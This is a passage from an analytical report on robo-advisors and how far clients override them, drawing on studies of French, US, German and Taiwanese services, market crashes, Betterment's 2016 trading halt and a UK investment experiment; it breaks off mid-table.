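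Personal characteristics explain little about who acted on alerts. Older clients, men and people with larger accounts were somewhat more likely to rebalance. Clients 20 years older were about 4 percentage points more likely to do so, and men were less than 2 points more likely than women. Among clients who rebalanced, women were about 2 points more likely than men to do what the service recommended, and people with smaller accounts also followed it more closely.

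Falling markets made a much larger difference. From October to December 2018 and in February and March 2020, clients rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% in other months. Those who did rebalance during the downturns were as likely to follow the recommendation as those who rebalanced at other times. Clients therefore overrode the service mostly by doing nothing, and very few seem to have traded against it. If the service had carried out its recommendations by default, clients who did nothing would have had their portfolios rebalanced.

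Bianchi and Brière do not test why clients held back. One likely reason is that the advice becomes less comfortable to follow. Rebalancing after a rise means selling some of what has gained, which the disposition effect makes easy, but after a fall it means moving money out of bonds or cash and into stocks that have just lost value. Clients may also have avoided looking. The alert's details are on the website, next to the client's losses, and Brière's 2024 conference slides cite research showing that investors check their portfolios less when markets fall. Login data could help separate clients who rejected the proposal from those who never saw it, but the study's login records end in November 2018, partway through the first downturn.

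Ignoring an alert was not necessarily a mistake. The target came from answers a client might have given two years earlier. Someone who feared for her job in March 2020 had a new reason to hold fewer stocks, but the alert did not account for it.

### The price of leaving clients in control

To estimate what overrides cost, Bianchi and Brière calculated the returns that subscribers would have earned if the service had rebalanced every portfolio as soon as it sent an alert. Subscribers would have earned an extra 0.054% a year, or about €19 on the average plan balance of €34,811. (The article's introduction gives a lower figure of 0.025%, but their 2024 slides also give 0.05%.) From September 2017 to June 2021, the average cumulative return would have been 12.85% instead of 12.61%.

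The average conceals large differences between clients, including many who did better because they ignored the service.

| Position among subscribers | Actual return minus return with automatic rebalancing, per year |
|---|---|
| Highest-cost 1% | −4.1 points |
| Highest-cost 5% | −2.9 points |
| Highest-cost 10% | −0.7 points |
| Highest-cost 25% | −0.4 points |
| Lowest-cost 25% | +0.3 points |
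| Lowest-cost 10% | +1.0 point |
| Lowest-cost 5% | +1.3 points |
| Lowest-cost 1% | +8.7 points |

Much of this spread is probably due to luck. Ignoring an alert helped clients when stocks kept rising afterward, but hurt them when stocks were about to recover. Both happened between 2017 and 2021, and the effects largely offset each other. In a decade with a long decline or a steady boom, the average cost of ignoring alerts could be quite different, or even negative.

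Returns also don't fully measure the value of rebalancing, because its main purpose is to keep a client's risk at the level she accepted. Suppose stocks rise for two years and a cautious client ignores every alert. She earns more than she would have with automatic rebalancing, but she carries more risk than she agreed to and would lose more in a crash.

The estimate also covers only people who subscribed to a service that asks permission, a limit that strengthens the case for client control. Bianchi and Brière had no data on how many of them would have accepted a service that trades automatically. If even a few had refused, the benefits they lost could outweigh a cost of 0.05%.

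### How much of the higher return to believe

After fees, subscribers' annual returns rose 2.6 percentage points more than decliners' did, a large effect given that the average return was only 3%. The difference is 2.9 points when subscribers are compared with employees who never began the sign-up process, and 4.2 points when they are compared with employees without access to the service.

The extra stocks cannot explain this gain, because even if stocks had beaten bonds by 10 percentage points a year, a 3-point rise in the equity share would have added only 0.3 points. Bianchi and Brière attribute nearly half of the gain to better rebalancing. They compare subscribers with 1,295 people who declined to subscribe and whose equity share was already within 5 points of the recommendation, so subscribing would have changed little at first. Subscribers' annual returns still rose by 1.2 points more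 than those of this group.

That figure is hard to reconcile with how little subscribers lost by ignoring alerts. If responding to fewer than half of the alerts added 1.2 points a year, responding to the rest should have added much more than 0.05. Subscribers and decliners probably differed in some other way that affected their returns.

The study's check against luck doesn't fully rule it out. The check replaces each fund's actual return with the return predicted by its exposure to broad stock and bond factors, and again finds a gain of about 2.6 points. But the prediction uses the factors' actual returns in each month, so if subscribers happened to hold more stocks in good months, that luck still counts toward the gain. With constant expected returns, the gain shrinks to between 0.5 and 1 point, according to a footnote in the article.

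Bianchi and Brière calculate that an extra 2.6 points a year would add about €19,000 to the average plan over 17 years, against about €257 in fees. With an extra 0.5 to 1 point a year, the same calculation gives about €3,100 to €6,400.

The draft's results give further reason for caution. Its estimate of the gain over decliners was 5.6 points a year, more than twice the final figure, which is based on two and a half more years of data. In the draft's intention-to-treat analysis, returns rose by about 1 point more among employees whose firms offered the service than among those without access, although only 2.25% of those with access subscribed. If the service had caused the whole difference, each subscriber would have gained an extra 46 points a year, which is absurd, so most of the difference must have had other causes.

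The follow-up study uses the same return estimates to compare the benefits for men and women. The algorithm does not consider a client's sex, but women reported less tolerance for risk and so were recommended a smaller share of stocks. They were also less likely to subscribe, and the gap roughly doubled, from 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, when the service proposed a higher equity share. Bianchi and Brière conclude that men, who had previously earned about the same as women, went on to earn 0.43 percentage points a year more. This estimate assumes that around 40% of people subscribed, as in the research sample, which included every subscriber but only a fraction of those who declined. Only about 8% of people who began to sign up actually subscribed, so the effect on men and women as a whole was much smaller. Some of the men's higher return was also compensation for greater risk.

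Amundi, which employs Brière and supplied the data, had something to gain from a favorable result. According to the draft, subscribers paid an average fee of 0.05% of their savings, compared with 0.01% for other employees, and put about €84 a month more into their plans. Bianchi and Brière declare no material interest in the research. An outside service, cascad, verified that their data and code reproduce the published results. That check rules out errors in computation but does not show whether decliners are a fair comparison.

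## Services that manage the whole portfolio

When a French client ignored an alert, her portfolio was not rebalanced. Under delegated management, the service rebalances the portfolio even if the client does nothing. To override it, the client has to change their risk setting, ask for different holdings or leave the service.

Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid service, manages a client's whole portfolio. A new client answers questions about her goals and risk tolerance, and a human adviser explains the resulting plan. Once she accepts it, trading is automatic. The algorithm checks her holdings every quarter and trades if they have moved far from the target. She can still ask an adviser to change something. In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) had no record of such requests but understood them to be rare.

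Everyone who enrolled got the algorithm's allocation, so pass-through was close to 100% at the start. That figure mostly reflects how the service works. Vanguard had to persuade each client only once, to hand over the account, and 31% of those who showed interest did so.

### Vanguard's clients before and after

Rossi and Utkus examined 55,202 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard and signed up for its portfolio management service between 2015 and 2017. Their average age was 64, and the median client had $407,652 invested. The sample leaves out anyone who quit within six months, so it misses the clients who overrode the service soonest.

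| Average across clients | Month before sign-up | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Fund holdings in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Fund holdings in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Number of holdings | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The service mainly moved cash into bonds and replaced American funds with foreign ones, and the equity share barely rose. The fall in cash is somewhat exaggerated, because some clients sold funds in the months before they joined.

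Clients' portfolios also became much more alike. A year before sign-up, the share held in stocks ranged from 25% at the 10th percentile to 100% at the 90th. Afterward, it ranged from 40% to 85%. This protects people from their worst choices, but if Vanguard allocates too much to foreign stocks, tens of thousands of clients will hold too much of them.

Rossi and Utkus list lower fees among the benefits, but only the funds' fees fell. Vanguard charges up to 0.30% a year for the service itself, so a typical client's total cost rose from 0.23% to about 0.40%, or by roughly $690 a year on the median account.

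The researchers estimated each asset's expected return from how strongly it moves with a world stock index. They compared clients' holdings six months before and six months after adoption, which avoids most of the distortion from the extra cash. Volatility fell from 9.3% to 7.8%, while the expected return above the risk-free rate fell from 3.2% to 3.0%. The average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.38, or 16%. Clients' individual ratios improved by 10.9% on average, or by 7.4% when measured with an American index instead. The smaller figure suggests that part of the gain depends on treating a global portfolio as the ideal.

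These expected returns reflect only market exposure, so they appear to leave out fees. By a rough calculation, average return divided by average volatility improves by 12% before fees, but by only about 4.5% after subtracting fees of 0.23% from the earlier return and 0.40% from the later one. The fee also covers other services, including a retirement plan and access to an adviser.

The clients who gained most had previously held few stocks. Rossi and Utkus used boosted regression trees, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision rules, to predict each client's improvement from 14 characteristics. The share of a client's portfolio previously held in stocks accounted for 78% of the model's predictive power, and clients who had owned no stocks saw their Sharpe ratios rise by almost 0.3. Much of this is arithmetic, because a portfolio of cash earns almost nothing above the risk-free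 rate and nearly any mix of funds will improve its ratio.

Delegation also eventually led clients to log in less often, whereas the French alerts had the opposite effect. Clients logged in on five more days than usual in the month they adopted the service, but almost three years later they were logging in on 1.5 fewer days a month. People without the service averaged 4.3 days a month. Clients eventually saved about half an hour a month, which Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450 a year. They assume a wage of $72 an hour, although the median client was 65 and many were presumably retired. The advisory fee on the median account is about $1,220.

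Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, since clients chose whether and when to join. The algorithm set the new portfolios, but some clients might have bought index funds on their own. Vanguard employed Utkus as a researcher until 2020 and gave Rossi access to the data as an unpaid consultant.

### More risk at a German bank

Clients of a large German online bank took considerably more risk after they joined its robo-advisor. Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, followed 4,488 existing customers who joined the service between its launch in May 2014 and October 2017.

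The service gives clients more say than Vanguard's does. Clients enter an amount, a time horizon and a level of risk, and the algorithm proposes a mix of assets. For €5,000 invested for at least five years, it proposes 25% stocks at low risk, 50% at medium and 75% at high. Clients must then choose actively managed funds, exchange-traded funds (which mostly track an index) or both. The service suggests funds, ranked by cost, and clients can replace them.

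| Measure | Average before joining | Change in the whole portfolio | Change in holdings outside the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 44.6% | +9.5 points | +2.1 points |
| German share of stock holdings | 35.4% | −10.1 points | +1.0 point |
| Share in index funds | 11.6% | +20.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Concentration | 20.3% | −11.7 points | −1.4 points |
| Monthly purchases, relative to portfolio | 7.5% | +3.6 points | +1.2 points |

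These estimates compare each client with themselves over time and remove changes common to all clients in a given month. Concentration is the sum of the squared portfolio shares, so five equal holdings give 5 × 0.2², or 20%. Loos and colleagues count each fund as 50 equal holdings. The median was only 5.5%, but a minority of clients with very concentrated portfolios raised the average to 20.3%.

The portfolios of people who had previously invested on their own changed most. Their equity share rose by 9.7 points and their index fund holdings by 21 points, compared with 5.2 and about 5 points for those who had worked with a human adviser.

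Loos and colleagues also say that clients paid lower fees, but they report no estimate. Clients bought more often after joining, even when the first two months are excluded, and the researchers have not yet calculated what those trades cost.

Clients may have joined because they had already decided to take more risk. To test this, Loos and colleagues used the bank's marketing campaigns, which contacted customers at randomly chosen times. The equity share rose by 11.4 points among clients who joined after the bank had contacted them, and by 7.9 among those who joined unprompted. If clients' earlier decisions were the main cause, the increase should have been larger among the unprompted joiners. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because clients still chose whether to respond, as they did with the Indian broker's calls.

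The bank's records would allow a much better test. In 2014 and 2015, the bank targeted about 106,000 customers and randomly left out roughly 7,000 others. An intention-to-treat analysis of the two groups would avoid the problem, but the paper lists it as future work.

### What clients do with the money they still run

The Indian study could not show whether clients had learned to invest better or the optimizer's trades had merely improved their averages. Accounts that clients still manage on their own are a cleaner test, because the algorithm places no trades in them. If clients are learning, those accounts should improve too.

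At the German bank, clients' portfolios outside the service improved only slightly. Their equity share rose by about a fifth as much as in the whole portfolio, and their share in index funds by less than a tenth as much. The preference for German stocks grew a little stronger. Even these small changes may not come from learning, because a client who wants to reorganize her finances might adjust everything at once.

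A second German study, which had a comparison group, found no lasting change. In *The Effects of Robo-Advisers on Stock Market Participation and Household Investment Behavior*, Skiera (2021) used data from another online bank, which began offering a fully automated service in October 2017. He compared 9,551 people who joined that year with 9,767 other customers. For those who already had investments in 2016, he tracked their self-managed accounts through 2018, adjusting for differences in their earlier portfolios.

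Clients showed little sign of copying the algorithm, although they received an email about every trade it made for them. It bought only diversified funds and made about 83 trades a year for each client, compared with the 22 or so that clients had made themselves in 2016. They became no more likely to own funds, and the share they held in exchange-traded funds grew no faster than other customers' did. Their own trading rose by about 1.6 trades a year in 2017 and fell back by the same amount in 2018. Copying the algorithm's frequent trading would have cost them money, because the bank charged at least €4.95 for each trade of their own, while the algorithm's annual fee covered its trades.

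Skiera's test covers little more than a year after adoption, and many of the clients already owned funds, so they had less to learn. They were also only trying the service out, giving it about a third of their investments on average, and 40% put in the minimum of €10,000. Still, both German studies suggest that delegated management changes what people own far more than how they invest, so a client who leaves would probably keep few new habits.

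The service may have mattered more for people who had no investments. Of its users who were already bank customers in 2016, 36% had no portfolio there that year, compared with 7% of the comparison group. Skiera argues that these users wouldn't otherwise have invested, because the number of people who started investing without the service did not fall after its launch. But his comparison sample was probably too small to detect people who had planned to invest another way and switched to the service, and he could not see accounts at other banks.

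### Opening the service to smaller savers

Wealthfront provides stronger evidence on who starts using these services. On July 7, 2015, it cut its minimum balance from $5,000 to $500 without warning. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) studied 9,702 clients who made deposits between December 2014 and February 2016. It defines the middle class as the second and third fifths of Americans by liquid assets, who have between $1,000 and $42,000.

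Middle-class investors made up 15% of Wealthfront's clients before it cut its minimum from $5,000 to $500, and 30% of those who joined afterward. The number of wealthier newcomers did not fall, and the poorest fifth still did not join. The old minimum had evidently been an obstacle, since 55% of earlier middle-class clients had opened their accounts with almost exactly $5,000, and two-thirds of middle-class newcomers started with less. Wealthfront's heavy advertising that summer does not seem to explain the middle-class increase, because the company spent more in richer areas and the increase was no larger where it advertised more.

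Wealthfront offered no human adviser and traded without asking clients first. Clients could choose a different risk score from the one it recommended, but had little other control over the portfolio. They could also leave, but 98% of new clients kept their accounts open through the study, which covers at most eight months after the cut.

To see how Wealthfront would change people's investments, Reher and Sokolinski compared each of 1,913 portfolios that investors had loaded into its free review tool with the one it would have assigned to the same person. For middle-class investors, the average expected return was 8.0% in their own portfolios and 10.2% in Wealthfront's. Wealthfront's portfolios also had lower volatility (13.7% versus 20.9%) and a higher Sharpe ratio (0.75 versus 0.45).

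Exposure to the stock market was nearly the same in both. The higher expected return comes from more bonds and more value stocks, which are cheap relative to measures such as the company's book value. This explains why the study seems to contradict the one on Vanguard, where expected returns fell slightly. In Rossi and Utkus's main model, an asset's expected return depends only on how much it moves with the world stock market, so bonds add little. Reher and Sokolinski use five factors, two of them for bonds, and assume that each will continue to earn its historical average. The clients also differed. Vanguard's already held mostly mutual funds, while the median investor in the Wealthfront data had only 8% in broad index funds. Neither calculation measures what clients earned.

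### Whether the added risk pays

Reher and Sokolinski estimate welfare with a model of an investor's whole life. Each year's consumption, C, gives her utility of

C^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is her risk aversion, which they set at 4. An extra dollar is then worth less in good years than in bad ones, so the model does charge her for risk. The welfare gain is the percentage increase in yearly consumption that would make her as well off under the old minimum as she is under the new one.

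For middle-class newcomers, the gain averages 0.77% of annual spending, or about $310 a year for someone who spends $40,000. The gain is 1.7% for those over 55 and 0.6% for those under 35, because younger people would soon have saved enough to meet the old minimum anyway. Reher and Sokolinski then removed the portfolio's advantages one at a time.

| Version of Wealthfront's portfolio | Welfare gain |
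|---|---|
| As offered | 0.77% |
| With clients' own stock-market exposure | 0.72% |
| With their own exposure to value and small-company stocks | 0.46% |
| With their own level of diversification | 0.23% |
| With their own bond exposure | 0.20% |

Most of the benefit depends on bonds continuing to earn high returns for their risk. The historical averages end in 2017, after more than three decades of falling interest rates, which pushed up bond prices, so they may overstate future returns. The benefit also depends on what the client would have done otherwise. Someone who would have bought a target-date fund, which shifts from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches, gains only 0.23%.

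The German bank's clients are a better test of whether holding more stocks pays, because their equity share rose by 9.5 points. A simple way to weigh the extra return against the extra risk is

yearly gain = (new share − old share) × excess return − ½ × γ × (new share² − old share²) × variance

where the excess return and variance are those of a diversified stock fund. With the equity share rising from 44.6% to 54.1%, the answer depends on both the market and the client.

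| Assumption about stocks | Client with risk aversion of 2 | Client with risk aversion of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess return 5%, volatility 18% | +0.17% a year | −0.13% a year |
| Excess return 7.6%, volatility 14.7% | +0.52% a year | +0.32% a year |

The second row uses Reher and Sokolinski's figures for the American market, and both clients gain. Under the more cautious assumptions, the nervous client would have been better off with her old equity share. The calculation leaves out the benefit of better diversification, which doesn't require a larger equity share.

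German clients did pick their own risk level, which is some evidence that they wanted the risk. But the bank decided that "medium" meant 50% in stocks, and a client who chose it may not have realized how much she could lose. If stocks fall by 30% and nothing else changes, a portfolio with 54% in stocks loses about 16%, compared with 13% at the old share. A client who sells at that point takes the larger loss and misses any recovery.

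## The market crash of 2020 and the urge to sell

US stocks fell 34% between February 19 and March 23, 2020, as the coronavirus spread. They then rose 36% by the end of May, but from a lower base, so they were still about 10% below their peak. Investors who sold early in the decline and bought back in late March did well, while those who sold in late March and stayed out took nearly the whole loss and missed the rebound.

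Panic selling is the abrupt sale of most of a person's risky investments in response to losses. In *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021) looked for it in the records of 298,556 households at a large US brokerage from 2003 to 2015. They counted a panic sale when the value of a household's risky holdings fell by at least 90% within a month and its net sales were at least half of the starting value. About 0.1% of households panic sold in an ordinary month, and 0.31% did in October 2008, the worst month in the data. Over the 13 years, 9% panic sold at least once.

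The measure does not show why households sold, so some of them probably just needed the money to buy a house. But the sample includes only households with an account still open at the end of 2015, so it leaves out anyone who sold everything and closed their account for good. Of the panic sellers in the sample, 31% had not bought risky assets again by then. Selling paid off when markets were deteriorating rapidly and cost money when they were improving.

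Vanguard's *Cash panickers* (2020), a company study, illustrates how fast the verdict on selling can change. Fewer than 0.5% of the firm's self-directed investors moved entirely into cash during the crash and stayed there through May. The table gives the share of these investors who were better off than if they had kept their old portfolios.

| Measured from February 19 to | Retirement-plan members | Other households |
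|---|---|---|
| March 31 | 56% | 58% |
| April 30 | 31% | 32% |
| May 31 | 16% | 14% |

These figures leave out people who sold and bought back before the end of May, some of whom may have timed it well.

A robo-advisor can respond to a crash by trading for the client, either selling risky funds or buying more of them to restore the target allocation. It can also warn her before she sells, slow her down, or simply carry out her order. Warnings are easy to send but hard to target at the right clients. Elkind and colleagues trained a neural network to predict panic sales a month ahead, and it caught about 70% of them and correctly cleared about 81% of other households. Among 100,000 households in a month like October 2008, it would flag about 215 of the 309 future panic sellers, along with more than 18,000 households that were not going to panic. Clients may also disregard a warning, as the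 French savers did with most of their alerts when markets fell.

### An algorithm that cut risk during the crash

Liu, Yang and Wen (2023), in *Judge me on my losers*, studied a robo-advisor that traded for its clients by moving their money into safer funds. It ran on an online investment platform in Taiwan, where clients could pick investments themselves and also hand some of their money to the algorithm. The researchers had daily records of each client's holdings and transactions. Monthly records would have obscured most of what happened in a crash that lasted about five weeks.

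The researchers matched users of the robo-advisor with clients who did not use it but had similar personal characteristics and similar portfolios before the crash. They then compared the two groups' returns in the four weeks before and the four weeks after February 24, 2020, which they took as the start of the crash.

Both groups lost money, but the users lost significantly less. On an average portfolio of $43,208, the difference was $1,599, or 3.7%, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024). The newspaper also reports a "daily performance advantage of nearly 13%", which cannot be right, because it would add up to far more than 3.7% within days. The intended figure was probably 0.13 percentage points a day, which comes to about 3.7% over 28 days.

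Both groups traded at similar rates, so the advantage didn't come from trading more often. The algorithm moved money into less risky funds, while the other investors traded without reducing their risk. Younger and less experienced clients gained more than other users because they had handed over a larger share of their money.

Liu and colleagues found that the advantage came from the money the algorithm managed. The users may still have been more cautious in ways the records don't show, but then the money they managed themselves should have lost less too. The two groups had also earned similar returns in normal markets. This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm caused the smaller losses, though users may have given it a different kind of money from what they kept.

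The users' results in the 2020 crash are weak evidence that the algorithm will do as well in the next one, because they all depended on one system's response to one crash. Adding more clients to the sample would do little to show whether that response was skill or luck.

The study is also weaker evidence about panic than it first appears. Mochen Yang, one of its authors, told the newspaper that a robo-advisor can help amateurs who are likely to panic, but the investors without one did not, on the whole, panic. They kept their risk where it was, as financial advisers usually recommend, while the algorithm sold, and they lost more as a result.

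### Whether the gain survived the rebound

The main comparison covers the four weeks from February 24 to March 23, the day US stocks reached their low. That period includes most of the fall and none of the recovery, so it is the most favorable one for anyone who had cut risk.

Suppose three investors each start with $100,000, with 60% in US stocks and the rest in cash that earns nothing.

| What the investor does | Value on March 23 | Value on May 31 |
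|---|---|---|
| Leaves the portfolio alone | $79,600 | $93,900 |
| Cuts stocks to 30% once they have fallen 15%, and stays there | $84,900 | $92,500 |
| Rebalances to 60% stocks at the bottom | $79,600 | $96,800 |

The investor who cut risk was $5,300 ahead of the passive investor at the market's bottom but about $1,300 behind ten weeks later. To keep her lead, she would have had to buy stocks again early in the recovery.

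According to the Minnesota Star Tribune, the Taiwanese users kept their advantage in the upturn that began in late March. This is an important point in the algorithm's favor, but the report could mean either that the users earned more during the upturn or only that their earlier lead had not yet disappeared. If the algorithm stayed in safer funds, the lead would have shrunk as the market climbed.

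*Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* (2019) used the records of Belgian investors to simulate a robo-advised twin for each one. During the 2008 financial crisis, the median twin held cash and lost nothing, while the median human investor lost 29% a year. Before and after the crisis, the median human did better, which suggests that a defensive algorithm can mean lower returns in other years.

### Services designed to keep clients invested

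Betterment and Wealthfront take the opposite approach to the Taiwanese algorithm. They tell clients that people who try to time the market usually do worse than those who buy and hold, as *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019) notes, and present automated management as a way to resist the temptation. Their software rebalances in a crash, so it buys stocks as they fall. This worked well in the spring of 2020, but in a decline that lasts for years, it adds to the losses for as long as prices keep falling.

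*Good old lockdown*, by Boulu-Reshef and Jones, examines the leading French robo-advisor, whose clients can only deposit money, withdraw it or change their risk profile. Withdrawals rose from 74 in February 2020 to 141 in March, roughly one for every 100 clients. The March withdrawals totaled €2.5 million, while the service received 3,785 unscheduled deposits worth €10.2 million that month.

Those deposits include new clients' first payments, which don't show how existing clients reacted. But people who had joined by mid-2019 also became more likely to add money during the crash. The analysis also leaves out changes of risk profile, which is a larger gap. A frightened client could have switched from mostly stocks to the safest profile, which holds only money-market funds, without withdrawing any money. The study also has no comparison group, and these clients were unlikely to panic anyway.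 They were in their mid to late 30s on average, planned to invest for 10 years or more, and had typically chosen a risk level of 7 out of 10.

Reacting to recent results seems to hurt users of automated advice in at least one other market, peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend to one another online. INFORMS's *New Research Analyzes Investor Reaction to Robo-advisors* reports that users often did worse after changing how much they relied on a robo-advisor in response to its latest performance.

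### When clients could not trade

On June 24, 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Betterment made no trades from the market's opening at 9:30 until noon. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that clients were unaware of the halt. ThinkAdvisor (2016) wrote that Betterment had emailed clients about it, but InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016) reported that the firm told only the financial advisers on its institutional platform, not ordinary investors.

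Betterment said it was waiting for bid-ask spreads to return to acceptable levels. The spread is the gap between the price at which an investor can sell a fund and the higher price at which she can buy it. Each trade costs her about half the spread, so if it widens from 0.02% to 0.5%, selling $20,000 of the fund costs about $50 instead of $2. Waiting for the spread to narrow avoids the extra cost, but a 1% change in the fund's price in the meantime would gain or lose her $200.

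Competitors, including Wealthfront and SigFig, kept trading. SigFig's chief executive said a halt made sense only when trades were not going through properly, which was not the case that day. Television hosts told Betterment's chief executive, Jon Stein, that the halt also stopped clients from buying at lower prices. They asked whether the firm would protect clients from buying into a sharp rally too.

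The client agreement allowed Betterment to limit access during volatile markets but did not specify what would trigger or end a halt, as CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) notes. Of 644 readers of the institute's newsletter who answered a poll, 66% said firms should never limit clients' trading in response to market events without permission. Another 15% would allow it in extraordinary situations, and 19% would allow it when the firm believed it was in the client's best interest.

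Betterment defended itself by saying that it is a discretionary adviser, which makes trading decisions for its clients, not a platform for day traders. That is a good reason to delay the algorithm's own trades, which clients have delegated, but a poor reason to delay a client's order to sell, which is one of her few ways to override the system. A provider that charges a percentage of assets also earns more when clients stay, so it has a motive for delay besides their welfare.

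Whether a delay is defensible depends largely on whether the client knows about it and can insist on trading anyway. Betterment's routine pause in the first half hour of each trading day is easier to defend, because the client agreement discloses it and it applies whether prices are rising or falling. A screen that showed the client the current spread and asked whether she still wanted to sell would steer her with a relevant reason and leave the choice to her. The unannounced halt prevented clients from acting on their decisions without changing anyone's mind. Stein later said the one thing he would do differently was to put a notice in the app (Shidler, 2016, *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading*).

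Technical failures can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Bloomberg News' *U.S. robo-advisor sites crashed amid market rout* (2018) reports that the websites of Wealthfront and Betterment crashed on February 5, 2018, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 4.1%. InvestmentNews' *Market pullback presents robo-advisers with biggest test yet* (2018) describes a surge of clients trying to reach their accounts. Betterment said its log-in problems lasted about 30 minutes and that automatic rebalancing continued, so its algorithm could trade while many clients could not override it.

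Some of them may have been lucky to miss the chance to sell, but an outage is no safeguard against panic. Vanguard and Schwab customers also had trouble logging in that day. One of the brokerage app Robinhood's outages in March 2020 came during an exceptional one-day rise, as Fortune (2020) reported, and kept people from buying.

### The tariff sell-off of April 2025

After President Trump announced tariffs on nearly all US trading partners on April 2, 2025, the S&P 500 fell more than 12% in four trading days, then regained most of the loss by the end of the month. The evidence on how robo-advisor clients behaved is mainly company statistics, which are much weaker than the daily account records from Taiwan.

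Wealthfront announced that deposits into its automated investing accounts were 330% higher on April 3, 2025, than on the day before. On April 9, most deposits arrived before news of a 90-day tariff pause sent stocks sharply higher. The company did not say how much clients withdrew or how many lowered their risk scores, and readers can infer little about the sums involved from a one-day percentage increase. Clients had grown cautious before the fall. *Retail investors are buying the dip* (Adamczyk, 2025) reports that more new money at Wealthfront went into cash than into investments in February and March.

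Even if few Wealthfront clients sold, the service may not be the reason, because most people without a robo-advisor also left their investments alone. More than 91% of Vanguard's self-directed investors made no trade between April 3 and April 9, according to company figures in Kiplinger's *Don't Veer Off Course at the First Sign of a Squall*. Only about 3% of Vanguard's five million savers in 401(k)s, the main type of US workplace retirement account, reacted quickly, a company executive said in Bloomberg Government's *Congress’ 401(k) Tweaks Insulated Plans From Tariff Panic Trades* (2025).

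Defaults probably account for some of this calm, since many employers automatically enroll workers in target-date funds. Vanguard (2025) reports that 1% of savers who held nothing but a target-date fund traded in 2024, compared with 11% of other savers without an adviser. Savers who never chose a portfolio may pay less attention to it, so the fund itself may not explain the whole gap.

Across the whole market, investors appeared less calm. S&P Global (2025) found that individual investors sold a net $7.48 billion in the first week of April and bought back $7.32 billion over the next three weeks. This is compatible with the earlier figures because a small minority of investors can move billions of dollars. In a Vanguard illustration, a balanced portfolio returned 2% over the period, while one that moved to cash on April 8 and stayed there lost 8%.

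Vanguard's clients behaved similarly in early 2026, when conflict with Iran unsettled markets. Vanguard's *Investor behavior* (2026) reports that 14% of them traded over about six weeks, and that buyers of stocks outnumbered sellers by nearly four to one. The sellers had a median age of 56, compared with 40 for the buyers. Someone close to retirement has less time to recover from a loss, so selling some stocks in a falling market may be sensible. A service that treated every such sale as panic would slow down some of the clients with the best reasons to sell.

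## A ten-week experiment comparing advice with automatic execution

The French service waited for clients to approve each trade, while Vanguard's traded unless they objected. Comparing the two cannot show how much the need for approval matters, because they also had different clients, funds and markets. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) isolated the effect of approval in an experiment that randomly assigned people to invest alone, to receive an algorithm's recommendations, or to have the same algorithm carry out its recommendations unless they overrode it. Advice alone brought portfolios closer to the researchers' benchmark, and automatic execution brought them closer still.

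### The game and the payments

In May 2022 the researchers recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online studies. Half were women, the average age was about 40, and incomes were roughly typical for the country. In a session of about ten minutes, participants read about an investment game, and those in the two robo groups also read about the algorithm. They then decided whether to join, and 742 reached the game.

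Each player started with £50 and could change their investments once a week for ten weeks. At the end, the researchers picked 100 players at random and paid them what their portfolios were worth, an average of £20.38. Each player therefore had about a 13% chance of being paid, and nobody could lose their own money.

Each week, a random draw selected one of three equally likely outcomes. The table shows what £1 in each asset became.

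| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Average | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | £2.80 | £0.10 | £0.10 | £1.00 | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | £0.10 | £2.80 | £0.10 | £1.00 | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.36 | £0.92 | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset A represents cash losing value to inflation, but much faster than in reality. A player who left her £50 there for ten weeks would end with £17.43. Assets B and C hedge each other. An equal mix of them pays £1.45 in two outcomes out of three and has the same average payoff as either one alone.

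Asset D always pays less than a mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, which pays £1.23, £1.23 and £0.42 in the three outcomes. D can still look attractive because it pays more than any other single asset in two outcomes out of three. A real-world equivalent would be an expensive fund that tracks the same index as a cheap one.

### From a lottery choice to a benchmark portfolio

To measure attitudes to risk, Lambrecht and colleagues had every participant choose one of five lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes that they actually paid out. They translated the choice into a value for risk aversion, γ, and used the same utility formula as the Wealthfront study. From week 4, a player who puts a share f of her money into the equal mix of B and C, and the rest into A, has an expected utility of

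⅔ × u(0.90 + 0.55f) + ⅓ × u(0.90 − 0.80f), where u(x) = x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

The algorithm recommends the f that maximizes this. With this formula, the best share does not depend on the player's wealth or how many weeks remain, so the algorithm can treat each week separately.

| Lottery prizes | Assigned γ | Benchmark share in A, weeks 1–3 | Benchmark share in A, weeks 4–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.95 or £0.95 | 3 | 98% | 93% |
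| £0.80 or £1.13 | 2 | 97% | 89% |
| £0.70 or £1.30 | 0.8 | 92% | 76% |
| £0.40 or £1.80 | 0.2 | 66% | 19% |
| £0.05 or £2.08 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The average choice was between the second and third lotteries, so under the benchmark a typical player would hold most of her money in the asset that steadily loses value. One choice over about a pound is weak evidence on which to base ten weeks of advice. The researchers call the utility formula restrictive and the values of γ at the two ends somewhat arbitrary.

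### What each group did

| Outcome | Alone | Advice only | Default execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an email address to join the game | 80% | 81% | 79% |
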